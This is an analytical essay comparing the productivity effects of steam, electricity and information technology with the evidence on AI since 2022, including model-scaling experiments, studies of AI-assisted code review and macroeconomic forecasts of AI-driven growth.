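The available measures of change after 2004 conflict, even on its direction. Productivity growth slowed, broadband spread about as fast as radio had, survey respondents placed enormous value on search engines, and many students wished that the apps they used every day would disappear. There is no agreed way to combine these results. In the Facebook experiment, users became happier and less polarized but less informed, and whether society gained depends on how much weight one gives to each effect.

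The figures do allow a rough limit on the economic benefits. If Intel's chip prices had fallen from 2004 to 2015 at the rate they did from 2006 to 2011, computing power per dollar would have grown about 135-fold. Filling the whole productivity gap would have raised output by 15%. The survey values imply a larger benefit, as the medians for search, email and maps add up to about $29,600 a year, or 70% of average disposable income. Even if all of that value had been new since 2004, and other free services had added as much again, people's gains would have been far less than proportional to the growth in computing power.

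This limit excludes effects that people don't experience as a personal benefit, such as changes in politics or friendship. It also can't show whether life changed more in the smartphone age than in the radio age, because no one ran comparable experiments in 1935 to find out how much money listeners would have accepted to give up radio for a year.

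## Whether technologies give one burst of change or several

Steam, electricity and information technology each had a period when they added unusually much to economic growth. The table compares those periods, showing contributions in percentage points a year. The electricity estimate comes from Crafts's *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (2001), and there is no comparable estimate for the years after 1929. The steam figures are also from Crafts, and the information technology figures are from Byrne and colleagues.

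| Technology | First practical use | Peak contribution | Size of peak | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1769 (Watt's patent) | 1850–1870 | 0.41 | 0.31 in 1870–1910 |
| Electricity, United States | 1881 (first power stations) | 1919–1929 | 0.98 | |
| Information technology, United States | 1954 (General Electric's payroll) | 1995–2004 | 1.50 | 0.64 in 2004–2012 |

The table omits smartphones and free online services because most of their benefits fall outside measured output.

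The peaks began 81, 38 and 41 years after first use, but these delays depend on the starting point. Steam engines were pumping water out of mines before Watt improved them, so steam's delay was arguably longer. Counting from the first spreadsheet for personal computers, in 1979, would cut computing's delay to 16 years.

The sizes are only roughly comparable. About 0.7 of electricity's 0.98 points comes from the efficiency factories gained by giving each machine its own motor. Crafts based this on a comparison of industries by David and Wright, in which the change added 2.4 points a year to multifactor productivity growth in manufacturing, half of the acceleration in the 1920s. Manufacturing was about 30% of the economy, so the change added 0.3 × 2.4, or 0.72 points, to growth in the whole economy.

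The figures for steam and information technology leave out gains of this kind. If electricity's figure left them out too, its peak would be under 0.3 points, lower than steam's. If computers caused half of the extra efficiency growth in other industries during the boom, information technology's peak would be about 1.9 points instead of 1.5.

### Changes that can happen only once

Gordon argued in *Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (2012) that a great invention leads to a series of smaller improvements, which eventually use up its potential. He expanded the argument in his book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016).

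Many of the resulting changes can happen only once. In 1885, the average housewife in North Carolina walked 148 miles a year carrying 35 tons of water. Running water ended this work in American cities between 1890 and 1930. Travel between cities sped up from 25 miles an hour by train in 1870 to 550 by Boeing 707 in 1958, but airliners now fly somewhat slower to save fuel. Women's entry into paid work between 1965 and 1990 raised the hours worked per person, so income per person grew faster than output per hour. That could last only while the share of women with jobs kept rising.

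US productivity broadly fits this account. Output per hour in the whole economy grew by 2.3% a year from 1891 to 1972, which Gordon attributes mostly to electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water, chemicals and modern communications. Growth then slowed to 1.4% a year until 1996. Computers and the Internet raised it to 2.5%, but only for eight years.

In 2012, an hour of work produced $53.90. It would have produced $49.60 if the 1972–96 trend had continued, and $83.20 if the 1948–72 trend had. By this reckoning, the computing boom recovered only about 13% of the hourly output lost to the earlier slowdown.

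The contrast between 81 years and eight is misleading, because the first figure covers five groups of inventions and the second covers one. Factory electrification alone brought roughly a decade of very fast growth, much as computing did, and a second acceleration came later.

Gordon also asks audiences whether they would rather keep running water and indoor toilets but give up everything invented since 2002, or keep the new inventions and carry their own water. They laugh because the answer is obvious. But the question compares one of the most valuable inventions in history with a single decade of electronics, and people would also choose plumbing over the inventions of most earlier decades.

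The main benefit of any invention arrives only once. Americans had already gained from the railway and the telegraph by 1870, and larger changes followed. Gordon's thesis therefore depends on the further claim that the most valuable changes have already happened. This is hard to deny for some of his examples. Heating and cooling cannot improve on a room's most comfortable temperature, and the share of Americans living in cities, which rose from 25% to 80%, cannot exceed 100%. The claim is less clear for health. Life expectancy rose from 45 years in 1870 to 79. It improved three times as fast in the first half of the twentieth century as in the second, but nobody knows how far it can rise.

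Gordon himself warns against predicting the end of innovation. He attributes much of the slowdown he forecasts to causes other than innovation, including an aging population, rising inequality and debt.

The inventions may also not explain all of the long boom. Gordon noted in earlier work, summarized in NBER's *The New Economy in Historic Perspective* (2000), that the United States restricted immigration and trade between the 1920s and the 1960s. This made labor expensive and gave firms a reason to use less of it. Productivity growth slowed at about the time the country reopened to immigration and trade.

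### Inventions that prompt further inventions

A technology might keep producing new gains if each advance makes others worthwhile. *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg 1992, published in a journal in 1995) builds on this idea with a theory in which the makers of a general-purpose technology and the industries that use it each have more reason to innovate when the other does. A faster chip makes new kinds of software worth writing, and the software attracts buyers who pay for research into the next chip.

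The same link can delay progress. A chip maker that sells at an ordinary market price doesn't receive the extra profit that software firms make from its chips, and software firms don't receive the extra profit they bring to the chip maker. Both therefore invest less than would be best for the two together. Each side also has trouble forecasting what the other will develop. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg conclude that if the two sides deal only through ordinary sales, innovation will be "too little, too late" on both sides.

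The theory allows for several bursts but doesn't predict how many. Crafts describes a common version in which a technology has little effect at first, then brings a surge in growth, and then fades as its uses run out. Growth slows if the next technology isn't ready by then. Steam fit this pattern less neatly because railways, steamships and factory engines made their largest contributions at different times.

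Computing could also bring more than one burst of productivity growth. Byrne and colleagues suggested in 2013 that growth might be pausing between the eras of the personal computer and of handheld devices and constant connection. The personal computer had taken more than a decade to affect growth, so the newer devices might too. But growth stayed slow until 2019, so any second burst must have begun later.

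### A lasting rise after the Industrial Revolution

The Industrial Revolution raised growth in the leading economies, and growth there has never returned to the old rate. According to Gordon, income per person in Britain grew by about 0.2% a year over the four centuries to 1700, and by 1906 it was growing by a little over 1% a year. Income doubles in about 350 years at the first rate and in less than 70 at the second.

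Steam added almost nothing to growth before 1830, so it cannot have been the main cause of the Industrial Revolution's faster growth at first. Yet Crafts (2004), in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution*, found that technical change as a whole, including the new equipment that embodied it, explained all of the acceleration in labor productivity. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, described the essence of the Industrial Revolution as the "invention of a new method of invention", which raised the long-run rate of technical progress.

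A new machine raises output once, however useful it is, while a better way of finding new machines raises the growth rate for as long as it keeps working. This difference could explain how a series of one-time gains can occur alongside faster growth.

The Industrial Revolution brought gradual change. In Crafts's growth accounts, multifactor productivity in Britain did not grow from 1760 to 1780. It then grew by 0.3% a year until 1831 and by 0.75% a year until 1899, but by only 0.05% a year from 1899 to 1913. An economist in 1913 might have concluded that the Industrial Revolution was one long burst. Crafts warns that these figures depend heavily on which years begin and end each period, and that statistical tests of the full series show at most a slight weakening in growth.

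### Adoption lags between countries

A technology that gives each country one burst of change can give the world several, because countries adopt it at different times, as Britain and the United States did with steam. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and reported in 2010 that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention, and adopted newer ones sooner. Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon they first adopt a technology but had fallen further behind in how widely they use it.

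Suppose a technology adds one percentage point a year to a country's growth for ten years, and four regions of equal size adopt it 15 years apart. World growth is then a quarter of a point higher during four ten-year periods over 55 years, with five-year gaps. If the regions adopt it ten years apart instead, world growth is a quarter of a point higher for forty years without a break.

The slowdown after 2004 does not follow this pattern, since it happened in almost every rich country at once. This is also a problem for Gordon's thesis, because most rich countries had no productivity boom in the late 1990s, and so the end of a computing boom can hardly be the main reason their growth slowed.

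### The productivity J-curve

Some of the delay, and some of the burst that follows, may come from errors in measurement. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) treat the retraining and reorganization that a new technology requires as investments, though accountants record most of them as ordinary costs. Measured productivity is therefore too low while a firm is making these investments. It is too high once they raise output, because accountants don't count the new procedures as capital. On a graph, the error first dips and then rises, like a J.

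In an invented example, a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit of output a year. For two years, ten of them stop producing and redesign the firm's procedures. The new procedures then add three units a year for ten years before becoming out of date.

| Year | Measured output | Apparent efficiency compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | – |
| 1–2 | 90 | 10% lower |
| 3–12 | 103 | 3% higher |
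| 13 onwards | 100 | The same |

The firm gave up 20 units of output and later gained 30, a return of about 7% a year. If that is a normal return, the firm built an asset and used it until it wore out, without ever becoming more efficient. An economist who overlooked the asset would report a two-year slump, a 14% jump in year 3 and a boom that ended ten years later.

For a whole economy, Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive a formula that simplifies to

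measured productivity growth − true productivity growth = u × (g_K − g_I)

Here u is unmeasured investment as a share of output, g_K is the growth rate of the capital stock and g_I is the growth rate of investment. Suppose that recorded investment in a technology is 2% of output and that each dollar requires two dollars of unmeasured investment, so u is 4%. If investment grows by 25% a year and the capital stock by 10%, measured productivity growth is 0.6 percentage points too low. If investment growth later slows to 5% while the stock still grows by 10%, measured productivity growth is 0.2 points too high. The error disappears once investment and the capital stock grow at the same rate, even if the unmeasured investment continues.

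Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated the hidden investment by comparing the stock-market value of companies with the assets on their books. If investors pay much more than a dollar for each dollar of recorded software, the difference may be the value of the training and procedures that go with it. After correcting for this, they put US multifactor productivity 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017, with software having the clearest effect.

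From 2004 to 2017, official figures understated productivity growth by an average of about 0.3 percentage points a year. The phase in which they overstate it had apparently not begun.

This explains little of the slowdown. Labor productivity growth fell by 1.5 percentage points after 2004, and an error of 0.3 points would explain a fifth of that fall only if there had been no error before 2004. The data begin in 1961, and spreading 11.3% evenly over the years to 2004 gives an earlier error of about 0.25 points a year, so the error may hardly have grown after that.

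The method also relies on share prices being right. If investors are too optimistic about technology companies, or if those companies earn high profits because they have few competitors, the calculation counts the excess value as hidden capital.

Some delays can be explained without a J-curve. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention "Engels' pause", a half-century of British industrial innovation during which wages stagnated, as an example of a long period of investment. An IMF article (2025) attributes steam's slow start to its small share of the economy, a simpler explanation that also applied to early business computers.

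### Steady growth from uneven bursts

US income per person grew an average of about 1.9% a year from 1860 to 2007, according to Gordon. If each technology gives only a temporary boost, it seems odd that growth has stayed near 2% for so long.

Overlapping bursts could produce a steady growth trend. Suppose that each technology adds 0.5 percentage points a year to growth for twenty years, then 1 point for twenty years, then 0.5 points for another twenty, and that a new one arrives every twenty years. At any time, one technology is starting, one is at its peak and one is fading, so they add 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 2 points a year. Growth stays at 2% indefinitely, even though each technology raises it for only sixty years. If one technology fails to arrive, growth falls to 1.5% for twenty years, 1% for the next twenty and 1.5% for the twenty after that.

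Actual growth has been less even. Gordon's figures for income per person imply these growth rates:

| Period | Growth in US income per person, % a year |
|---|---|
| 1906–1929 | 1.0 |
| 1929–1957 | 2.5 |
| 1957–1988 | 2.2 |
| 1988–2007 | 1.8 |

The slowest economic growth came in the years when American cities were getting electricity, cars, paved roads and running water. Gordon calls this a puzzle and suspects the statistics are wrong. If they are right, some of the greatest changes in daily life came while the economy was growing slowly.

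Overlapping bursts are only one possible explanation for the long-run average. Bloom and colleagues found that it takes more and more researchers to keep up the same rate of progress, so steady growth may have required steadily growing effort. The average also doesn't show whether any one technology permanently raised growth, because a permanent rise from a new method of invention would look the same as a long succession of level effects.

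### What a handful of cases can support

Three technologies in two countries are a weak basis for a general rule, especially since economists chose them because they turned out to matter. The comparison leaves out technologies that people expected to be just as important but that came to little. According to Gordon, for example, people in the late 1940s widely predicted that every family would have its own vertical-takeoff airplane within a generation.

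Economists also date booms with hindsight. Any series that goes up and down has a best decade, with slower growth on either side. The dates can also change with the method. Gordon adjusted the American figures for changes in the workforce and for government-owned capital that private firms used. NBER reports that in the adjusted series, the long boom ran steadily from 1891 to 1972 instead of peaking between 1928 and 1950.

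The three cases give some reason to expect a long delay, since each technology contributed most to growth decades after its first use. They provide much less evidence about what happens after the peak. Only two have later figures, and in both the technology's contribution fell but remained substantial.

A forecast avoids hindsight. In a public bet described in *The Coming Productivity Growth* (2021), Brynjolfsson predicted that productivity growth in US private nonfarm business would average more than 1.8% a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. Gordon bet against him, and the loser will give $400 to charity. Growth has averaged 2.2% a year so far, so Brynjolfsson is ahead and will win if it averages at least about 1% a year for the rest of the decade. If he wins, the result would show that growth can recover after a long slowdown, but not which technology was responsible.

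## AI since 2022

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the computing power used to train the leading language models has grown several-fold every year, while output per hour worked in the United States has grown by 2 or 3% a year. That contrast alone is weak evidence about AI's effects, because many other things affect productivity. Better evidence comes from experiments that give people different models and from software development, where records cover every stage between writing code and releasing a product.

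### Computing power, spending and prices

According to the Yale economist Ali Merali's *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), the computing power used to train language models rose about 10,000-fold, or about 13 doublings, between GPT-2 in 2019 and the leading models of 2025. Among the models he tested, training compute grew about 6.1-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips improves by 49% a year, so most of the growth probably came from developers spending more on each model.

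In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates that American spending on data centers and their equipment is about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year, already more than in the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s. Mint's *U.S. economy set to deliver remarkably resilient third quarter growth* makes a broader comparison, in which capital spending on AI-related goods and services has risen by about 1.2% of GDP since early 2020, slightly less than the 1.5% rise over the same stretch of the 1990s Internet boom.

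Some of the extra spending reflects higher prices. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, notes that prices of computers and related equipment had been falling but rose at a rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026. He attributes the rise to demand for chips. If prices keep rising, growth in spending will overstate growth in computing power, and the long fall in the price of computing will have stopped for at least some buyers.

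### How much time a better model saves

Merali tested how much more people get done when they use a model trained with more computing power. He recruited over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, mostly through an online research platform, after screening out about 90% of applicants. He randomly assigned each participant one of 13 language models or no model. Participants did tasks from their own professions, such as revising a report on a planned expansion, analyzing a statistical test or comparing vendors' contracts. The tasks took 26 minutes on average. Merali paid $15 per acceptable task and another $15 if experienced professionals graded the work at least 5 out of 7.

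Access to any AI model helped people finish faster, which raised their base earnings per minute by 81%. It also raised their average grade from 3.3 to 3.9.

The gains from better models were much smaller. People using a model released a year later took about 8% less time, or two minutes less on a 25-minute task. A tenfold increase in the total computing used to train a model was associated with about 6% less time, or 1.8% per doubling.

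Merali used these two results to divide the yearly saving between computing power and better algorithms. Computing power, at 6.1-fold growth a year, accounts for 4.8 of the 8.3 percentage points saved, or 58% (his abstract gives 56%). He attributes the remaining 3.5 points to algorithms, though they also include the effects of better training data and anything else that improved over time.

The split is very uncertain. If training compute made no difference, chance would still produce a slope at least that large about 30% of the time. The evidence for the total yearly saving is stronger, but Merali assigned the group without AI a release date of November 2022. If his regression includes that group, part of the 8% may reflect the effect of having a model at all.

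Taken at face value, his results imply that working speed rises with training compute raised to the power 0.026. This exponent is near the bottom of the range that Thompson and colleagues found for chess, weather forecasting and other fields. Another paper titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024) reported an earlier experiment with 300 professional translators, in which a tenfold increase in training compute raised speed by 12.3%, for a higher exponent of about 0.05. Translation may suit language models better than consulting does. Less skilled translators gained four times as much as the others.

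#### When people make the model's work worse

Merali also graded work that the models did alone. The table covers tasks that needed only analysis and writing.

| Who did the work | Average grade out of 7 |
|---|---|
| People alone | 3.5 |
| Weaker models alone | 3.3 to 3.7 |
| Stronger models alone | 5 to 6 |
| People with any model | About 4.3 |

Grades for work the models did alone rose by 0.51 points with each tenfold increase in training compute, but grades for people using the models did not rise. People improved the weak models' work and made the strong models' work worse.

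Merali concludes that people can improve only on work slightly better than their own. Participants may also have described the task to the model less fully than he did, or settled for an answer that looked good enough. In each case, an employer could avoid the loss by letting the model do the whole task. The experiment doesn't show how often that would be safe, since someone still has to notice when the model is wrong.

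The measured gain from AI was small, and possibly zero, for tasks that required people to operate other software, such as building a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. This result is already dated because participants could only exchange text with a chatbot, while many current systems can operate software themselves.

### Writing code and releasing software

Programmers were among the first to use AI heavily. They usually submit their work as a pull request, a bundle of proposed changes to a program that colleagues check before merging it into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company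 put no limit on spending for AI tools.

The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, an increase of 109%. Some of that rise happened throughout the company and may have had other causes. He and colleagues compared developers only with coworkers in the same month and estimated that AI increased pull requests by 46%. Two stricter methods gave increases of only about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. But developers chose when to start using the AI tools and how much to use them, so the true effect could be well below 46%.

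The evidence suggests that developers did not game the measure, for example by splitting one change into three, though a public target gave them a reason to. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the gain began when each developer started using AI, not when the company announced the target.

The early gain was about 12%, and it grew over the following months. Pull requests rose by 44% in code collections created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the smaller increase could be due to chance. This pattern resembles the spread of electric motors, which raised output most in new factories, but the newer code also used more modern programming languages and tools.

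Spending grew much faster than output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly bill for its main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer, about 20-fold, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. The 20-fold figure overstates the growth in total AI spending because developers were switching from another tool. The spending may still have been worthwhile, because if an engineer costs $15,000 a month, $856 adds less than 6%, and even a modest increase in useful work would pay for it.

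#### Who checks the code

The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to check. The company responded mainly by giving the work to machines:

- The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.
- The share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.
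- The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

The bottleneck had moved from writing code to checking it, and the company partly removed this bottleneck within months by changing its practice. It is unclear whether this lowered the quality of the software. The share of changes that developers had to undo did not rise, and in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. But these measures would miss security holes and code that becomes hard to maintain.

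*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes the same argument at other companies. One side regards human review as the obstacle to higher productivity, while the other wants people to remain accountable at every step. One company, StrongDM, tells its AI agents that code "must not" be reviewed by humans.

#### From lines of code to users

Developers can merge code into a project without releasing it to users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, through three generations of AI tools. The first generation suggested code as people typed, the second wrote and edited code alongside them, and the third could finish an assigned task alone. The study measured output at each stage, including commits (saved sets of related changes)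 and releases (versions packaged for users).

| Stage | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool, as a multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Lines of code are a particularly poor measure, since AI tools may write longer programs for the same purpose.

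Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. Their estimates fit an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for the people who review it and prepare releases. In the model, even unlimited code would raise the number of releases by only a limited amount. Their estimate is close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy, although it describes stages within one industry.

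They compared each developer with a similar one from a year earlier, because by the time of the study too many people were already using AI. Anything else that changed during that year could therefore affect the results. They found no effect when they applied the same method to coding tools that don't use AI, which makes this less of a worry. Hmm

The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, mildly on Google Play and hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise on any of the four, and a growing share of new apps had almost no users.

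The new apps may be worse than earlier ones, or people may need time to find the good ones. People have no more hours for using apps than before, and Gordon made the same point about the Internet. The figures also leave out software that companies write for themselves. If a shop owner has AI write a stock-keeping program, the shop benefits, but the program does not appear in any app store.

Demirer told MIT Sloan that firms should look at where people spend too much time and see whether AI can help. Speeding up one stage does little if the work then waits for someone to approve it.

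### Building data centers and using AI

Building data centers for AI can raise GDP whether or not anyone benefits from the finished systems. Furman estimated this effect with the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centers and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. But about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to American output. In the model, the extra spending raised GDP by about 0.3%.

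Rising AI share prices also made households richer, so they spent more. With this extra spending included, the boom raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points. If the boom ended and the stock gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the next year.

The research firm Capital Economics estimates that AI investment alone added about 0.3 percentage points to growth in 2025 and expects a similar addition in 2026, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth*. This is somewhat larger than Furman's estimate of 0.3%, which is the total effect since mid-2024.

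Data centers may also be displacing other projects. Private investment outside data centers, computers and communication equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Baker reports that builders in some areas cannot find enough construction workers.

None of these estimates includes gains from using AI. Furman believes AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but he calls the signs "debatable and not large".

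### Productivity, jobs and adoption

The Tribune reports that US labor productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026. It grew by 2.1% over the previous four quarters, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The quarterly figure may rise further, because officials later raised their estimate of GDP growth for that quarter from 3.4% to 4.3%, according to The Standard's *US third-quarter GDP growth revised sharply higher* (2026).

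Annual figures do not show US productivity growth accelerating as AI spread. Productivity grew by 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025, according to revised figures in *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami*, a report in the Polish newspaper Parkiet. Both rates are above the 2007 to 2019 average, but so is average growth since late 2019, a period that began three years before ChatGPT's release.

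Greater efficiency in making computers and chips contributed to the 1990s boom, but its effect is also much weaker now. American firms import most of the computers they put in data centers, so much of the progress in making them raises productivity in other countries.

In the Census Bureau's survey, the share of US firms using AI rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026. That is about six percentage points a year, almost exactly the pace at which radio, television and broadband spread through American homes. Firms and households are not directly comparable, however, and the survey counts a firm that uses a chatbot to write a few letters the same as one that has reorganized its work around AI.

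The US job market doesn't show mass displacement. The unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November*, although employers cut 6,000 jobs that month and the labor force had shrunk by about a million in a year. These totals could hide harm to young workers. When firms lay off few people but also hire slowly, those looking for a first job suffer most, whether or not AI is the reason. Separating AI's effect from that of a general hiring slowdown requires comparing young people in jobs that AI does well with young people in other jobs.

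These figures all leave out some benefits to consumers. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues found a mean value of $124.50 a month for chatbots. At that value, every 100 million users would gain about $150 billion a year, equivalent to 0.4% of US GDP. At the median value, they would gain only about $14 billion. Nearly all of this gain is new since 2022, unlike the value of search engines.

### From 0.7% to 20% in ten years

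The economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He calculated that AI would raise US multifactor productivity by about 0.7% in total over ten years, and by closer to 0.5% after allowing for tasks that are harder for AI to learn. Merali used the same method with different numbers and got 20%.

| | Acemoglu | Merali |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI can affect | 19.9% | 19.9% |
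| Share of those that firms can profitably automate | 23% | 100% |
| Gain on each task | 27% | 175% |
| Labor's share of costs | 57% | 57% |
| Product of the four | 0.7% | 20% |

Acemoglu's 27% figure came from early studies of call centers and writing tasks. Merali started from the 81% gain in his own experiment and assumed the time per task would keep falling by 8% a year. Halfway through the decade, people with AI would then be 175% more productive than people without it.

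Merali's total is too high for his own assumptions because multiplying the four numbers works for small gains but not for one of 175%. The affected work makes up 11.3% of costs (0.199 × 0.57). If firms kept doing tasks in the same proportions, a 175% gain on each affected task would raise output by 7.8%. Output would rise by only 12.8% even if AI did all of that work instantly and for free. If firms instead shifted toward the cheaper tasks enough to keep those tasks' share of spending constant, the 175% gain would raise output by about 12%.

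Acemoglu's estimate may also be too low because the 19.9% comes from a 2023 study, and AI can now do work that it could not do then. Both calculations hold the number of tasks fixed, but Jones and Tonetti's history of automation suggests that most of the gain from better machines came from using them for more tasks.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a view closer to Acemoglu's through a different argument. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products. They expect the economic effects to take decades, as with electricity, because people and organizations change slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

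The company that He and colleagues describe provides evidence for both sides. Better tools moved the bottleneck to human reviewers, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But the share of pull requests labeled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90% in roughly a year, and the company changed its review practices just as quickly. The company was unusually willing to adopt the tools, and mistakes in its industry are often easy to undo, so a hospital or a bank would probably move more slowly.

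People who expect large but delayed gains from AI can point out that earlier technologies required years of reorganization. During such a period, measured productivity may understate actual productivity, a pattern called the productivity J-curve. But a technology with small effects would look the same at first, which weakens this argument.

AI companies' revenue may help settle the dispute sooner. Fast revenue growth shows that customers expect to benefit, though some of their spending may go to experiments they later abandon. Stephen Brown of Capital Economics told CBS News that the major AI companies would need about $2 trillion in revenue by the early 2030s to justify the current level of investment. He considers revenue that high very unlikely.

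Acemoglu's inputs imply that the labor in all the tasks firms will profitably automate within ten years costs 2.6% of GDP, or about $880 billion a year in today's economy. American firms would not keep paying more than that for AI to do those tasks. If they spent well over that amount on AI year after year, his estimate of how much work AI can profitably take over would have to be too low.

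## The argument that AI will differ from earlier technologies

Acemoglu's estimate assumes that people will go on doing most tasks. Economists and AI researchers who expect much larger effects reject that assumption, and they regard the history of steam, electricity and office computers as a poor guide. Their argument has four steps:

1. Earlier machines took over some tasks and made workers more productive at the rest.
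2. Production still needed people for the rest, so the supply of labor limited output however cheap the machines became.
3. If computers can do all the work that production needs, labor no longer sets a limit.
4. An economy can build computers much faster than it can raise and train people, so output can then grow as fast as computing power.

Nordhaus illustrates the third step with aircraft. Going from two pilots to one doubles each pilot's productivity, but going from one to none removes the limit. Earlier technologies never reached that point, so their slow effects aren't direct evidence against the argument.

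### Restrepo's model of an economy run on computing power

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo worked out what would follow if the third step came true. Restrepo, who teaches at Yale and sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic, assumes that computers can do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, and that the total supply of computing power grows without limit. He offers little evidence that these assumptions will hold.

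He distinguishes essential work, which must increase for output to keep growing, from work that can stay fixed as output grows, such as live performance or hospitality. Essential work might include producing energy, delivering goods and advancing science. Because the number of workers is fixed, computers end up doing at least part of every essential task as the economy grows.

Once they do, an extra worker has the same value as a certain amount of extra computing power. If all work is essential, output is

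Y = A × (Q + H)

Q is computing power, H is the computing power needed to replace all human workers, and A is the output from each unit. In this model, people and computers add to each other's output, whereas in the constant-share model they multiply it. In an invented example, A is 1 and H is 100.

| Computing power | Output | Labor's share of income | Rise in output from the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
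| 100 | 200 | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 9% | 91% |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 1% | 99% |

On this argument, output eventually grows in proportion to computing power, as is popularly inferred. Workers still have jobs, and each earns what it would cost to replace them with computers. Their wages level off while output keeps rising, so labor's share of income falls toward zero.

Restrepo shows that total wages would still be at least as high as before AI. If they were lower, a group of workers could earn more by setting up on their own and producing as people did before AI. The proof fails if the owners of machines outbid these workers for land or energy, though he thinks AI would also help expand the supply of both.

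When computing power will overtake labor depends on how much computing power human brains have, which nobody knows. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ calculations a second for one brain and about 10²¹ for all the world's computers. Eight billion brains would then have between 8,000 and 8 million times the computing power of the world's computers. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the stock of computing power in AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022. At that pace, computers would match the brains in 8 to 13 years. This calculation assumes that AI systems use computing power as efficiently as brains do, and that spending on chips keeps growing at its recent rate.

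How smooth the change would be depends on what limits automation. If computing power is scarce, firms automate tasks one at a time as they can afford to, and workers move gradually to other tasks. If computing power is plentiful but know-how is scarce, firms automate each task as soon as someone works out how, and workers' pay drops suddenly when their last remaining task is automated.

Restrepo also models the case where computers do research. If new ideas get harder to find, research work has to grow β times as fast as technology to keep progress steady, where β measures how quickly the difficulty rises. When computers do the research and computing power grows at a rate g, technology grows at g/β and output at g × (1 + 1/β). If g is 20% a year and β is 2, output grows by 30% a year.

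Growth in Restrepo's model is fast but steady because the model takes the growth of computing power as given. If a richer economy spent its extra income on building computers faster, growth could keep speeding up.

### When a few tasks stay hard

Restrepo's result requires computers to do all essential work. In a 2017 model by Aghion, Jones and Jones, the tasks that machines cannot do limit economic growth, even if machines do most of the others.

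The table shows output as a multiple of its starting level if computers take over tasks that earn 90%, 99% or 100% of today's income, people keep doing the same amount of the rest, and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5.

| Doublings of computing power | 90% automated | 99% automated | 100% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 5 | 7.8 | 24 | 32 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 91 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 10 | 100 | 1,048,576 |

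With 1% of tasks left to people, output can never rise more than 100-fold, though the limit has little effect after one doubling. At an elasticity of 0.3, which Jones and Tonetti now use, the limit is only 7.2-fold with 99% of tasks automated and 2.7-fold with 90%.

These limits are too low if the displaced workers can do the remaining tasks. With 90% of tasks automated, ten times as many people could work on the other 10%, which would raise the limit from 10-fold to 100-fold at an elasticity of 0.5. With 99% automated, it would rise from 100-fold to 10,000-fold. Retraining everyone to do the hardest 1% of tasks is implausible, so the true limits probably lie between the lower and higher figures.

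Even a tenfold rise would be enormous, since income per person takes about 120 years to grow that much at the long-run American rate of 1.9% a year. So although hard tasks make endless growth in proportion to computing power impossible, they don't rule out several decades of extraordinary change.

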